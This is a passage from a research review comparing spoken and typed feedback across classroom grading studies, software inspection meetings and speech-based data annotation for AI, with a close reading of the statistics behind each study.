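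Alharbi and Alghammas (2021), in *Teacher Written vs. Audio Feedback on Undergraduates’ Written Assignments*, also found that recorded and written feedback differed in quantity and content. They compared the comments an instructor gave through Google Docs on 15 pairs of tasks by students at a Saudi university. Students who preferred the written comments liked that they focused on a particular issue in the assignment, while some students found the recordings difficult because they were long and detailed.

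Leaving small errors out of feedback could affect the finished work. *Impact of teacher written vs. audio feedback on EFL undergraduates' writing* (Alharbi, 2021) summarises an experiment in which Morra and Asís (2009) counted the errors in students' drafts before and after feedback. Errors of grammar, vocabulary and mechanics increased in the final drafts of the group that received recordings. Students who rewrite whole paragraphs to improve the argument will probably make some new small errors, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that the teachers had missed any.

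These results differ from the Duke experiment, in which students made more of both lower-order and higher-order comments when they recorded. One possible reason is that teachers correct a lot of grammar when they write. The Duke students made less than one lower-order comment per written review, by the earlier estimate, so speaking could not reduce that number by much.

### Screen recordings

If teachers leave out small errors only because describing their location is tedious, letting them point at the page should help. They can do this in a screencast, the kind of narrated screen recording that Silva's students made. Penn and Brown's *Can Screencast Feedback Enhance Student Learning in Higher Education?* reviews 15 studies, selected from 502 search results, that compared screencasts with typed feedback on written work at universities. Five of these studies examined the language that lecturers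 used.

In Elola and Oskoz's (2016) study of an advanced Spanish writing course, the typed feedback focused on the form of the language, while the screencasts contained more and longer comments on content, structure and organisation. Cavanaugh and Song found the same division with audio alone, so being able to point at the text while speaking doesn't seem to have been enough to change it. But Elola and Oskoz's study had only four students, and the screencasts came with typed feedback, so the lecturer may have left the grammar to the typed comments.

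Screencasts also changed how firmly lecturers stated their criticism. According to Penn and Brown, Cunningham (2019) analysed the feedback of three lecturers who taught English as a second language. When they typed, they focused on deficiencies and wrote as authorities. In the screencasts they gave more suggestions and advice, and presented their view as one of several possible. This gives the writer more freedom, but it could make errors harder to count, because a researcher who hears "you might want to look at this date" has to decide whether the reviewer has reported an error or only wondered about one.

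Cavaleri and colleagues (2019) came closest to measuring whether the comments were useful. Among 20 students in Australia, 84% of screencast comments led to a positive change in the work, compared with 77% of typed comments. The odds of a successful revision were 1.59 times as high with a screencast. A successful revision requires the student to understand the comment and act on it, and usually requires the comment to be right. The measure doesn't cover errors that the lecturer never mentioned.

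Few of these comparisons isolate the effect of the medium. In nine of the 15 studies, the students who received screencasts also received text, ranging from highlights and brief marginal notes to full typed feedback. In one, by Harper, Green and Fernandez-Toro (2018), lecturers used the video to summarise the main points of the typed comments. Students who got both had more feedback, or at least got the important parts twice.

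### What students like

*Exploring Student Perceptions of Video-Based Feedback in Higher Education*, a review of 58 articles from 2009 to 2019, found that students overall preferred video feedback to text and described it as more detailed, clearer and more personal. The results for audio are more mixed. In Alharbi and Alghammas's study, 16 students preferred written feedback and 14 preferred recordings. Four of the seven students in Cavanaugh and Song's study preferred recordings.

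A student's preference is a poor guide to how many errors a critique points out. Laura preferred the recorded feedback because it explained the reasons for its criticism, even though she lost marks for errors it didn't mention. Students can also overlook what a teacher has said. In the Edinburgh experiment, the recordings contained far more justification of marks than the written feedback. Yet only 50% of the students who answered a questionnaire about the recordings thought the feedback justified their mark, compared with 52% for writing. Students did find the recordings easier to follow (81% against 47%), though one student in the written group blamed bad handwriting, which typing would have avoided.

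Video feedback usually contains fuller comments than written feedback, so testing whether students like video itself requires giving the same comments in both forms. *Channelling feedback through audiovisual presentations* (Máñez, Skrobiszewska and colleagues, 2024) did this with 171 trainee teachers in Spain. After each assignment, every student received the correct answers and an explanation. Two classes got these as text, averaging 1,136 words, and two as narrated slides, averaging 9 minutes. Students rated their satisfaction at 8.45 out of 10 for video and 8.18 for text, and the difference was not significant. Much of the usual preference for video may therefore come from what teachers put into it.

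### What students learn

A better critique can improve a student's later work only if the student opens it, understands it and applies it, often to a different assignment. So critiques can differ in quality even when a study finds no difference in later marks.

Chalmers and colleagues tested the students at the end of the course and looked at their marks for a full laboratory report in the following semester.

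| Average mark | Audio | Written | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions related to the coursework | 74.7% | 72.6% | 0.76 |
| Next laboratory report | 54.4% | 53.8% | 0.86 |

With 30 students in each group, these p-values imply a wide margin of error. The true effect on the test could range from about 12 percentage points in favour of writing to 16 in favour of audio. For the report, it could range from 6 points in favour of writing to 7 in favour of audio. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the true difference was at least about 20 points on the test or 10 on the report. Few changes in teaching have effects that large, and changing how comments are delivered on one piece of coursework is unlikely to.

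The test may also have measured learning only crudely. Students who had not volunteered for the study had scored significantly lower on the coursework than the audio group (46.1% against 53.1%), but they got 72.4% on the same test questions, almost the same as the written group. Chalmers and colleagues acknowledge that a selection of online questions is not a powerful way to assess learning.

Other experiments with audio have mostly found no effect either. Morris and Chikwa (2016), in *Audio versus written feedback*, gave 68 students either audio or written feedback. Alharbi reports that the two groups' grades on the next assignment did not differ significantly. Alharbi's own experiment reportedly found an advantage for audio, but its numbers are inconsistent. The p-value is 0.131 in the text and 0.024 in the table, and only 0.131 matches the reported test statistic. Each group is said to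 have 30 students in one place and 40 in another, but the ranks fit groups of 36. The safest reading is that Alharbi found no significant difference.

Results for screencasts are less consistent. Penn and Brown found seven studies that measured learning directly and judged the evidence inconclusive. They report that *A mixed-methods study of feedback modes in EFL writing* (Bakla, 2020) found no difference in revision among 33 learners of English who received text, audio or screencast feedback. Grigoryan (2017) found no difference in the number or type of revisions among 50 students, though those who also got screencasts improved more at addressing their purpose and audience. Ali (2016) reported better content and organisation in short essays by 63 students, but no gain in accuracy. The gains in these last two studies fit the tendency of spoken comments to focus more on larger problems, but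 both studies added the screencasts to typed feedback.

Kim (2018), whose students rewrote business letters, found the largest gain. Students who received screencasts scored 13.60 on average and those who received text scored 11.44, a difference of almost two standard deviations. It is hard to credit this difference to the medium because the screencasts also introduced students to Grammarly, a program that corrects grammar, which may have accounted for some of the improvement.

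In the Spanish study, the students who received video had higher course scores (7.46 out of 10, compared with 6.99), although they opened fewer of the messages (44%, compared with 60%). The difference in scores was significant only after the researchers adjusted for how engaged students were with their studies. From the published averages, the unadjusted p-value would be about 0.08. Máñez and colleagues suggest that video may take less effort to process and so help less engaged students most, but the statistical evidence that it helped these students most was borderline (p = 0.064).

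The researchers in the 2024 study also assigned whole classes, rather than individual students, to video or text feedback. With only two classes in each group, one unusually strong class could produce a gap of half a point. Each of the two instructors taught one video class and one text class, so the gap can't be explained by one being a better teacher. The instructors wrote the feedback first and then recorded the same content, so any benefit of the video arose after they had decided what to say. A later quasi-experiment, *Examining the impact of video-feedback and academic engagement on students’ feedback perceptions* (Máñez, Serrano-Mendizábal and colleagues, 2025), again studied how students perceive, review and learn from feedback.

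## Review meetings and written reviews of software

Researchers who study software review, unlike those in the classroom studies, often know which errors a document contains, so they can measure what share of the errors reviewers find and how many false alarms they raise. Since the early 1990s, many of them have asked whether reviewers find more errors by meeting to talk through the work or by reading it alone and writing down what they find. Part of the answer also applies to the separate question of whether people should speak or type.

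### How an inspection works

In a software inspection, several people check a piece of work, such as a section of code or a requirements specification, which sets out what a program must do. Each reviewer reads the work alone before the group meets. At the meeting, one of them, the reader, paraphrases the work part by part, the others raise problems, and a recorder writes these down. The author fixes the problems afterwards. *A Family of Empirical Studies* (2010), a set of lecture slides from the University of Maryland, reports that an inspection takes about 20 person-hours for every 300 to 350 lines of code, not counting setup or repairs.

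McCarthy, Porter and colleagues (1995) surveyed developers at AT&T for *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives* and found that they used the individual reading in different ways. Some searched for errors while reading and used the meeting mainly to tell the author about them. Others read only to become familiar with the work and searched for errors at the meeting. The second group will discover more errors at meetings even if they find no more overall.

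### Errors that first come up at the meeting

In *Does Every Inspection Need a Meeting?* (1993), Lawrence Votta examined 20 design inspections at AT&T. According to McCarthy and colleagues, a team that included Votta, reviewers already knew about most of the errors found in these inspections before they met, and only about 5% first came up at the meeting.

A later study of code inspections at the same company measured this share, the meeting gain rate, in much the same way and got 33%. Reviewers found no new errors in many of the meetings, but in some the rate was as high as 80%. McCarthy and colleagues used the field notes to trace the new errors in 40% of the inspections. Only 30% of these errors had come up during or immediately after a visible group discussion. If that held for all the inspections, discussion would account for about a tenth of all the errors found. The researchers acknowledge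 that this method is imprecise, since something said early in a meeting can help a reviewer notice an error much later. But reviewers may have found many of the new errors simply because they looked at the code a second time.

### Comparing a meeting with a nominal group

A team of three usually finds more errors than one person, whether or not its members talk. To separate the effect of discussion from the effect of team size, researchers compare the team with a nominal group, which has the same number of people working alone. The researchers pool these people's findings and count each error once. *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009) defines a nominal group as one whose reviewers do not communicate during the inspection.

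In the following invented example, a document contains 10 errors. Three reviewers read it alone and then meet.

| Invented example, 10 errors present | Real errors reported | Detection rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, alone | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Ben, alone | 1, 2, 5 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Cara, alone | 2, 4, 6 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Nominal group (their lists pooled) | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.6 | 6 |
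| The three after a meeting | 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 | 0.5 | 2 |

The team listed 5 errors after the meeting, more than the 3.3 that reviewers found on average but fewer than the 6 on their pooled lists. Having three reviewers therefore added 2.7 errors to the average reviewer's total, and the meeting then reduced the total by one, because the team found error 7 but dropped errors 3 and 5. The meeting gain rate doesn't show this loss. It is 20%, because one of the five errors on the final list was new.

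The meeting also removed four false alarms, which raised precision from 0.50 to 0.71. Its F1 score was slightly higher than the nominal group's (0.59 against 0.55).

Real teams have also lost errors in meetings, leaving out some that members had found alone. *Investigating the influence of software inspection process parameters on inspection meeting performance* compared the errors that members of 31 teams reported after reading a requirements document separately with those the teams reported after meeting. The pooled individual lists contained significantly more errors of every class, so on average the meetings lost more errors than they gained. Teams that put more effort into the meeting found more new errors there. Short meetings may leave too little time for discussion to help, or teams may have kept going longer when they were finding errors.

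### Meeting or reading again

Even a comparison with a nominal group isn't completely fair if its members stop working while the other team meets. McCarthy and colleagues therefore gave the solo reviewers the same amount of extra time. Their experiment at the University of Maryland used 21 graduate students in teams of three and two requirements specifications, one for a water-level monitoring system and one for a car's cruise control. The researchers had found 42 errors in the first and 26 in the second. These errors had arisen naturally, so the documents may have contained others that the researchers missed.

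Each team inspected both documents, using two of three methods. Every method had two phases of up to 2.5 hours:

- preparation, then a meeting to search for errors
- an individual search, then a meeting to collect the errors and look for more
- an individual search, then a second individual search, with no meeting

One team dropped out of its second inspection because a member was ill, leaving 13 inspections.

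| Average detection rate | Water levels (42 errors) | Cruise control (26 errors) | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare, then meet | 38% (1 team) | 15% (4 teams) | 19% |
| Search, then meet | 29% (1 team) | 23% (2 teams) | 23% |
| Search twice, no meeting | 47% (4 teams) | 42% (1 team) | 46% |

The reported averages exaggerate the difference between inspections with and without a meeting. Four of the five inspections without a meeting were of the water-level document, where teams did better with every method, while four of the five in the first row were of the cruise-control document. If the two documents are weighted equally, the rates are about 45% without a meeting and 26% or 27% with one. The gap is still large, but three of the six cells are each based on a single team.

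In one of the teams that searched twice, the three members reported a total of eight errors in the first reading and eight in the second, including repeats. They found 11 different errors overall, so the second reading must have added at least three that none of them had reported in the first.

The teams that only prepared for the meeting were at a disadvantage because they had to remember anything they noticed until the meeting. They could not take notes during the first phase, and the researchers collected the documents at the end of it.

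Porter later repeated the experiment with 27 professional developers. In *What Makes Inspections Work?*, Porter and Votta (1997) report that across the two groups, inspections without meetings again found more errors, and the two kinds of inspection with meetings did not differ significantly. Reviewers who searched alone in the first phase did about equally well whether or not a meeting would follow. The difference arose in the second phase, when reviewers found more new errors by reading a second time than by meeting.

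Meetings might still be worthwhile if they revealed a kind of error that people miss on their own. According to *A Family of Empirical Studies*, teams with meetings found 5 of the 42 errors more often than teams without, but only one of these differences was statistically significant. Chance could easily produce one significant difference in 42 comparisons. The experiment was too small to rule out that meetings modestly help people find some types of error.

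### False alarms and cost

*Does Every Inspection Really Need a Meeting?* (Johnson and Tjahjono, 1998) describes a similar experiment at the University of Hawaii, in which 24 groups of three used a computer system to review software. According to Tjahjono's 1996 thesis, evidently on the same experiment, the groups were students, and each reviewed two sets of source code, once together and once as a nominal group, with members working separately and their findings combined. Reviewing together did not find significantly more errors, and it took significantly more effort. Tjahjono did see group members help each other find errors, but this added little to the total.

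However, reviewing together was significantly better at reducing false alarms, and the participants preferred it. In the Maryland experiments, too, the inspections without meetings produced the most false alarms. Meetings can help because when a reviewer misreads a requirement and reports an error, a colleague who understands the requirement can say so. Without a meeting, the mistake stays in the pooled list until somebody checks it.

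In Maryland, reviewers working alone found more errors than teams that met for the same amount of time, and in Hawaii they found about as many with less effort. At both universities, then, teams that met seem to have found fewer errors for the effort. Porter and Johnson reanalysed both experiments within a common framework in *Assessing Software Review Meetings* (1997), and found many close similarities and some differences that they thought worth further study.

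Lucent Technologies, which made telephone equipment, then tried working without meetings. Its reviewers entered their comments in a web system named HyperCode, where colleagues could see them almost immediately and the author could start on repairs. Porter and Votta report that in early results this cut the calendar time of an inspection by about 25% with no apparent loss of effectiveness. The Maryland slides also mention a case study by Porter, Votta and colleagues of 3,000 industrial inspections, in which those without meetings were as effective as those with them. These comparisons are less informative about missed errors than the experiments, because nobody knows how many errors ordinary commercial code contains.

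### Spoken and typed meetings

In all these studies, dropping the meeting removed the discussion as well as the speech. *Improving Software Inspections with Group Process Support* describes a laboratory experiment that kept the meeting and changed how people communicated in it. Thirty groups of information systems students took part, ten in each of three conditions. The first set talked face to face with no shared record. The second set also talked, but wrote their findings on large sheets of paper that everyone could see. The third set typed their findings into a system that showed them on every member's screen.

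The groups that typed found the most errors. A shared record can't fully explain this, because the groups with paper had one too. But people who type can all contribute at once, as with the written forms at Harvey Mudd College, so the experiment doesn't show that typing itself helped anyone notice errors. In a survey afterwards, members of the groups that talked without a record reported more domination by one or two people than members of the typing groups did, but not significantly more trouble waiting for a turn.

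Typing also had drawbacks. The groups that typed submitted more duplicates, which the researchers left out of the error counts, and felt more overloaded with information. People who typed also accepted their group's findings less readily than those who talked without a record. They rarely used the system to ask each other what a comment meant, whereas people in the groups that talked sometimes asked why something was an error. Such questions probably help groups discard false alarms, so more false alarms may have stayed in the typed lists.

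Better software might reduce this problem. *A family of experiments to investigate the effects of groupware for software* (2006) found that tools for inspection meetings helped reviewers identify false alarms and lose fewer real errors, though many false alarms remained.

### What applies to an evaluator speaking alone

Besides speech, an inspection meeting involves partners, discussion, a second look at the work, and a recorder who has to turn what people say into a written list. A team can lose an error because somebody argues that it isn't an error or because the recorder doesn't write it down. Neither can happen to an evaluator working alone who records a spoken critique of a chatbot's answer, so the errors lost in meetings are a weak reason to avoid speech. That evaluator also shouldn't expect the fall in false alarms that meetings bring, because it seems to depend on having someone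 there who can disagree.

The results about reading are more relevant. The reviewers Votta studied had found nearly all their errors before the meeting began, and the Maryland teams found more by rereading than by talking. If people who evaluate AI outputs work similarly, those who save a few minutes by speaking their critique would probably find more errors by using that time to reread the output than by extending the critique.

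There seems to be no recent controlled experiment in which programmers speak their reviews of some code and type their reviews of other code. Such an experiment could build on the older studies, which used documents with known errors and a standard form for recording each error's location and description. Reviewers could fill in the form by voice or keyboard.

Such an experiment would have to allow for large differences between reviewers. Porter and Votta describe 88 code inspections at Lucent, from the same study that produced the 33% meeting gain rate. The size and function of the code and the choice of reviewers explained 50% of the variation in errors found. How the inspection was organised, such as the number of reviewers and teams, explained only 3%.

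The instructions reviewers follow also affect which errors they find. Porter, Votta and Basili tested this with 48 graduate students in 1993 and 21 professionals in 1995. Some reviewers followed a scenario, a set of steps for finding one class of error, while others used a general checklist or their own judgement. Those with scenarios found more of the errors they were looking for and no fewer of the rest. The checklist made no difference. In the 2009 comparison of code reading, reviewers with a checklist detected 34.5% of the 18 seeded errors, and those without one detected 42.8%. Differences in instructions could easily affect the results more than the medium does.

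## Speaking and typing when people annotate data for AI

Image annotation offers a more direct comparison of speaking and typing than software review does. Developers pay people to describe pictures and then train AI models on the descriptions. Describing a picture differs from criticising an answer, but in both tasks people must notice details and report them, and may leave some out.

### Why annotators started to speak

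Transcribing speech used to take more time than speaking saved. Annotators for *Connecting Vision and Language with Localized Narratives* (2019) took an average of 40.4 seconds to describe an image aloud, but transcribing the description by hand took another 104.3 seconds. Later projects used software to transcribe speech.

In *Molmo and PixMo*, Deitke, Clark and colleagues (2024) used speech to collect captions for 712,000 images. They had found that people who typed captions tended to mention only a few prominent things, and that long paragraphs took too long to type. They also wanted to keep the output of commercial AI models out of their data, and worried that annotators would paste it in. They treated each recording as proof that no such model had written the description.

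Annotators had to talk for at least 60 seconds, later 90, and answer seven questions, including ones about the number of objects, any visible text and the background. A language model then tidied the transcripts. The finished captions averaged 196 words, compared with 11 in COCO, an older collection of captioned photographs. Deitke and colleagues report that speaking gave far more detail than typing in less time, but their evidence seems informal.

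Speech alone can't explain the length of these captions. The captions in Localized Narratives were also spoken, but averaged only 37 words. The minimum time and the seven questions probably account for much of the difference. For the earlier images, the language model also combined descriptions from three people.

The spoken material was more useful after editing. A model trained on the raw transcripts got an F1 score of 45.2 out of 100 for its image descriptions, while one trained on the tidied captions got 53.0. To calculate these scores, GPT-4o split each caption into separate statements and compared them with what up to six people had said about the image. Asking the trained model for shorter captions lowered its recall but could raise its precision, because it kept to prominent things that were easier to get right. An evaluator who has to keep talking for 90 seconds might similarly report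 more real errors and more false alarms.

Much the same team still used speech for *Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which annotators described videos aloud. The finished captions averaged 924 words, but some of those words came from an AI model that described individual frames, so the figure overstates how much the annotators said.

### Speakers who write first

Some people write even when researchers ask them to speak. In *PanGEA*, Ku, Anderson and colleagues (2021) describe a project in which annotators moved through virtual copies of real buildings and recorded directions for others to follow. The researchers expected them to talk while looking around, but some explored first, drafted the directions in a text editor, and read them aloud at the end of the recording.

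The drafted directions were good, but they no longer matched what the annotator was looking at while speaking. They also contained more connecting phrases, such as "and then you will see". The team found it hard to make the software prevent drafting without restricting annotators too much, so they solved the problem with training.

A recording shows that somebody said the words, but not that the speaker composed them. An annotator for PixMo could have read out an AI model's caption. Writing a draft first would also undermine a comparison of spoken and typed critiques, because some of the spoken ones would be typed critiques read aloud. One student at Duke and one tutor in Edinburgh wrote drafts and then read them aloud.

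Unlike image descriptions, directions have a good built-in test of whether they are right. In Ku and colleagues' study, other annotators tried to follow the directions, and the software recorded where they went.

### The speaking and typing test in Chain-of-Talkers

In *Chain-of-Talkers (CoTalk)*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025) directly compared speaking and typing as part of a project to describe satellite images. They divided eight experienced annotators into two groups of four. In each group, two people spoke their descriptions and two typed them, all for the same images. The researchers counted units, meaning objects and their attributes.

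| Average per image | Speaking | Typing |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 46.65 | 33.15 |
| Time in seconds | 116.65 | 199.15 |
| Units per second | 0.40 | 0.17 |

The speakers gave 41% more units in 41% less time, so speech wasn't only a faster way to report the same details. The typists may have seen as much as the speakers but left out details that didn't seem worth typing. If so, speech would help evaluators report more of the errors they notice. Or the speakers may have noticed more because they could keep their eyes on the image while they talked, in which case speech would help evaluators notice more errors. The test doesn't show which explanation is right.

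Four people per medium is also a very small sample, and Shen and colleagues report averages without saying how much the annotators differed. Within the two groups, there are 36 ways to choose who speaks and who types. Even if every speaker had outdone every typist, chance alone would produce a split that clean, in one direction or the other, in 2 of the 36 assignments (5.6%). The result is a promising sign that speech helps, but eight people are too few to confirm it.

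Practice can matter as much as the medium. In another part of the study, untrained annotators gave spoken descriptions in sessions of roughly ten minutes. They produced 0.14 units per second in the first session, 0.46 in the second, 0.40 in the third and 0.25 in the fourth. Their speed more than tripled between the first two sessions, a larger difference than in the main test, where speakers were 2.4 times as fast as typists. Someone who compared first-session speakers with second-session typists could easily find that typing was faster.

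### How the units are counted

A language model extracts the units from the text of a description. It first corrects typing errors and removes connecting words such as "then". It then lists each object with its attributes, such as position, colour, amount, size, shape and material. This produces a tree with the image at the top, the objects below it and their attributes below them. Each link in the tree counts as one unit.

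The instructions to the language model include an example sentence about a green sea and some seaweed. Counting the links gives eight units:

| Object | Attributes | Units, including the object |
|---|---|---|
| Sea surface | green; "appears" | 3 |
| Seaweed | "a patch of"; green; under the bridge in the upper right area; "visible" | 5 |

Two of these units, "appears" and "visible", add almost no information about the image. Under the instructions, "a" and "an" also count as amounts, so "a car" has one more unit than "car". People who speak in full sentences could therefore score higher than people who type in note form, even if both report the same things.

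More importantly, the language model extracts the units without access to the image. If an annotator wrongly described the seaweed as red and placed it above the bridge, the sentence would still count as eight units. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they assume all the annotations are accurate. A unit count is therefore like the number of errors a reviewer reports before anyone checks which are real.

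Even if everything the typists wrote was correct, the speakers would still have given more correct units unless over 29% of theirs were wrong. If, to take an invented example, 95% of the typed units and 80% of the spoken ones were correct, the speakers would have given about 37 correct units per image to the typists' 31, but also about 9 wrong ones to the typists' 2. In a critique, those wrong units would be false alarms.

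The extra units may also have limited value. Shen and colleagues trained a model to match images with descriptions, then removed units at random. Removing 80% of them lowered the model's average score by only about 2 percentage points. The drop supports their view that units carry information, but its small size suggests that many units add little for this purpose.

### Longer descriptions and fuller ones

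Speech doesn't always make descriptions longer. *Presentation and Analysis of a Multimodal Dataset for Grounded Language Learning* (2020) compared 4,059 spoken descriptions of objects with the same number of typed ones. The average lengths did not differ significantly, nor did the mentions of colour, shape or the object's name. There may be too little to say about a single object for the speed of speech to matter, while a satellite image of a port has boats, houses, roads and trees to describe. If so, speech would help evaluators more with a long answer that contains many errors than with a short one.

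When people use more words in speech than in writing, the amount of content may increase much less. *Voice-Based AI Feedback in Higher Education* (2026) cites a 2024 survey study in which spoken answers had about three times as many words as written ones but only 0.3 more themes. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), people who spoke to an AI interviewer used an average of 609 words, about twice as many as people who typed. A word count alone is weak evidence that they made more points. For *When More Words Say Less* (2026), researchers had a language model lengthen image descriptions while keeping the information the same, which shows how easily text can get longer without adding information.

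### Checking spoken labels against known answers

An earlier experiment, reported in *Fast Object Class Labelling via Speech* (Gygli and Ferrari, 2018), did measure whether annotators were right. The researchers asked people which types of object from a fixed list appeared in each image. Some people clicked on an object and said its name, while others dragged a symbol from a menu onto it. The experiment therefore compared speech with a menu, not with typing, but the images came with known answers, so the researchers could calculate recall and precision.

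| | Speech | Menu |
|---|---|---|
| **List of 80 types** | | |
| Recall | 83.9% | 84.7% |
| Precision | 87.3% | 89.3% |
| Seconds per image | 13.1 | 29.9 |
| **List of 200 types** | | |
| Recall | 83.4% | 88.6% |
| Precision | 80.5% | 76.6% |
| Seconds per image | 12.0 | 31.1 |

Speech more than halved the time. Recall was almost the same in both groups with the shorter list, but with the longer list the speakers missed more objects and made fewer false reports. Different people used the two methods, so part of these differences may come from the annotators.

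The menu also showed its users what to look for. In early trials, speakers had lower recall than people who could see a list. Gygli and Ferrari then had the speakers practise until they had memorised the list, and let them consult it during the task. An evaluator speaking freely about an AI answer might likewise forget to check the dates or sources that a form would list.

Some of the speakers' misses may have been transcription errors. When the speech-recognition software was given the expected words in advance, its first result was right about 93% of the time, compared with about 70% without them. Speech recognition has improved since 2018, but researchers who count errors from automatic transcripts should still check some transcripts against the recordings.

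The speakers saved about 17 seconds per image with the shorter list and went on to the next image. Nobody tested whether they would have found more by using that time to look at the image again, as the reviewers in Maryland did when they reread a document.

### Reading in and speaking out

Shen and colleagues also tested whether annotators should read or listen to earlier annotators' descriptions. A language model wrote five questions about each description, moving from general ones to details such as whether all the houses had swimming pools. The eight annotators answered questions from both written descriptions and recordings. They got 100% right in 55.2 seconds when reading and 94% right in 70.2 seconds when listening. Listening took longer partly because they replayed the recording about twice on average. The questions tested whether people had understood a description, not whether they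 would notice a mistake in it.

Because reading and speaking each worked better than the alternatives, the researchers combined them. The first annotator describes the whole image aloud. Each later annotator reads the description so far and says what is missing or wrong, and a language model merges these remarks into the text. This continues until an annotator considers the description complete, which took 3.2 people on average.

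Two annotators working in sequence produced 36.72 units per image in 88.43 seconds, compared with 33.61 units in 118.30 seconds when two people described each image independently and a language model merged the results. Working in sequence therefore took 25% less time, although the paper gives the saving as 48% elsewhere. It helped mainly because people repeated each other less. The second person's units overlapped with the first person's by 30%, compared with 69% when both started from scratch.

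The later annotators had a job much like an evaluator's. They read a text that a language model had edited, compared it with the image, and spoke their criticisms. Their instructions told them to add what was missing and correct what was wrong, but although they added a lot, they rarely corrected anything.

Shen and colleagues think this was probably because the first descriptions were already accurate, which is plausible because experienced people wrote them. But nobody counted the errors in those descriptions, so we can't tell whether there were few errors to find or the annotators missed many. People who read a fluent description may also concentrate on what it leaves out and accept what it says. An evaluator could similarly suggest several useful additions to an AI answer while overlooking a false statement in it.

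Mistaken corrections could also introduce errors, because the language model is instructed to keep the later version when two annotators contradict each other. The error would replace the correct statement unless someone later in the chain noticed it.

### Spoken and typed critiques of AI output

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that assigns people to speak or type a critique of AI output. *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback in Vision–Language Models* (Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of giving feedback on AI output, but all of them use text.

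In *MMPE* (2020), professional translators corrected machine translations using a prototype that added speech, pen and touch to the usual mouse and keyboard. Speech seemed to suit replacing and inserting words, while pen and touch seemed better for deleting or moving them. The translators liked the new methods as additions to the mouse and keyboard, but not as a complete substitute. These results concern how translators make corrections they have already decided on, so they are little evidence of whether speaking helps anyone find errors.

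In *Say What?* (2026), students could speak or type when asking an AI model to write code. They were much more positive about typing and said a major advantage was that they could review and edit a request before sending it. If a spoken request needed editing, they felt they might as well type the whole thing. But one student found speech much faster, especially with a lot to write, and another liked to speak a rough idea first and then clean it up as text. An evaluator could also speak a rough critique and then edit the text, though these students were giving instructions, not looking for mistakes.

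A small change to Chain-of-Talkers would provide the missing comparison between speaking and typing. Researchers could add known errors to the descriptions before the later annotators read them, and randomly assign those annotators to speak or type their corrections. They could then count how many of the known errors each group found, and check any other errors the annotators reported against the images.

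The number of errors needed depends on the size of the difference the researchers want to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, a rough formula is:

*n* = 16 × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

Here *n* is the number of seeded errors that each group reviews, *p* is the average detection rate and *d* is the difference between the groups' rates. Distinguishing a detection rate of 50% from one of 60% (*p* = 0.55, *d* = 0.10) would take about 400 errors per group. Forty descriptions with ten errors each would be enough if every error were an independent test. In practice the study would need more, spread over many annotators, because a careful annotator tends to find more errors in every description.

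The researchers would also have to decide whether to give both groups the same fixed time for each description. Speakers could then use the time they saved to look again. Letting everyone stop when they liked would instead show whether speakers choose to use the saved time that way.

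## Four ways of typing corrections to AI video descriptions

Shahriari and colleagues had people check short AI descriptions of video clips and type feedback in four different ways. Some only answered yes or no, while others marked the wrong words, replaced them, or wrote feedback freely. The researchers measured how long people took and how good their feedback was, then used the feedback to train two AI models.

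### The task and the four groups

Participants watched a clip lasting a few seconds, read a sentence about it, and gave feedback. They had 30 minutes to check up to 100 clips. They took part online for extra credit, and their median age was 20. Each person used the same method throughout.

One description said that a person was carrying bags of books up the stairs, when the bags of books were really paper towels. The four methods produced this feedback on it:

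| Method | Feedback on the example | People analysed |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | "No" | 35 |
| Marking | selects "bags", "of" and "books" | 31 |
| Replacing | selects "bags of books" and types "paper towels" | 35 |
| Free text | types "Person carries paper towels up the stairs" | 35 |

The study began with 149 people, and the researchers excluded 13 whose average score was below 60%.

Half of the descriptions were entirely correct, 25% had one error, 15% had two, and 10% were completely wrong. The researchers had adapted the sentences from an existing collection of described videos and chosen the mix of errors themselves, though participants believed they were checking an AI model's work. This setup made it possible to score the feedback, but the errors may differ from those a current model would make.

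### How the scoring favours some methods

In the yes-or-no group, a right answer scored 1 and a wrong answer 0. For the other methods, the researchers split each description into components, such as the subject, action, object and place, and calculated a quality score:

*Q* = number of components handled correctly ÷ number of components

Handling a component correctly means keeping it if it is right, and correcting or removing it if it is wrong. The example has four components: "person", "carries", "bags of books" and "up the stairs". Only the object is wrong, so the possible scores include these:

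| What the participant does | Yes or no | Marking | Replacing | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports nothing wrong | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Reports the wrong object | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reports the object, but also wrongly rejects the stairs | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Reports the object and adds a correct detail | not possible | not possible | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The last row is above 1, the formula's maximum, because Shahriari and colleagues gave extra points for accurate additions, such as the colour of the towels. Only people who could type words could earn these points.

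Someone who misses the error loses a whole point in the yes-or-no group and a quarter of a point in the others. Suppose every description has four components, and all four are wrong in the completely wrong descriptions. If every group noticed 80% of the faulty descriptions and made no other mistakes, the yes-or-no group would average 0.80 across all the faulty descriptions and the other groups about 0.90, before any extra points.

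The 60% cutoff was also uneven. On the same assumptions, someone who marked nothing in any of the 100 descriptions would average 0.76 and stay in the study, but someone who answered yes every time would average 0.50 and be excluded.

Shahriari and colleagues acknowledge that the scales differ and put more weight on changes over time than on absolute scores. They treat the score as a measure of how much usable feedback people gave, not only of whether they were right. The score is therefore a detection rate only in the yes-or-no group, where the average on faulty descriptions is the share that people noticed.

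### Times and scores

The researchers measured the time from the start of each clip until participants submitted feedback, and adjusted it for clip length and the number of components. They reported differences between groups as Cohen's *d*, the difference divided by the typical spread of the data. A *d* of 0.8 usually counts as large.

| Comparison | Difference in time (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Marking slower than yes or no | 1.49 |
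| Replacing slower than yes or no | 4.69 |
| Free text slower than yes or no | 4.79 |
| Replacing slower than marking | 3.19 |
| Free text slower than marking | 3.29 |

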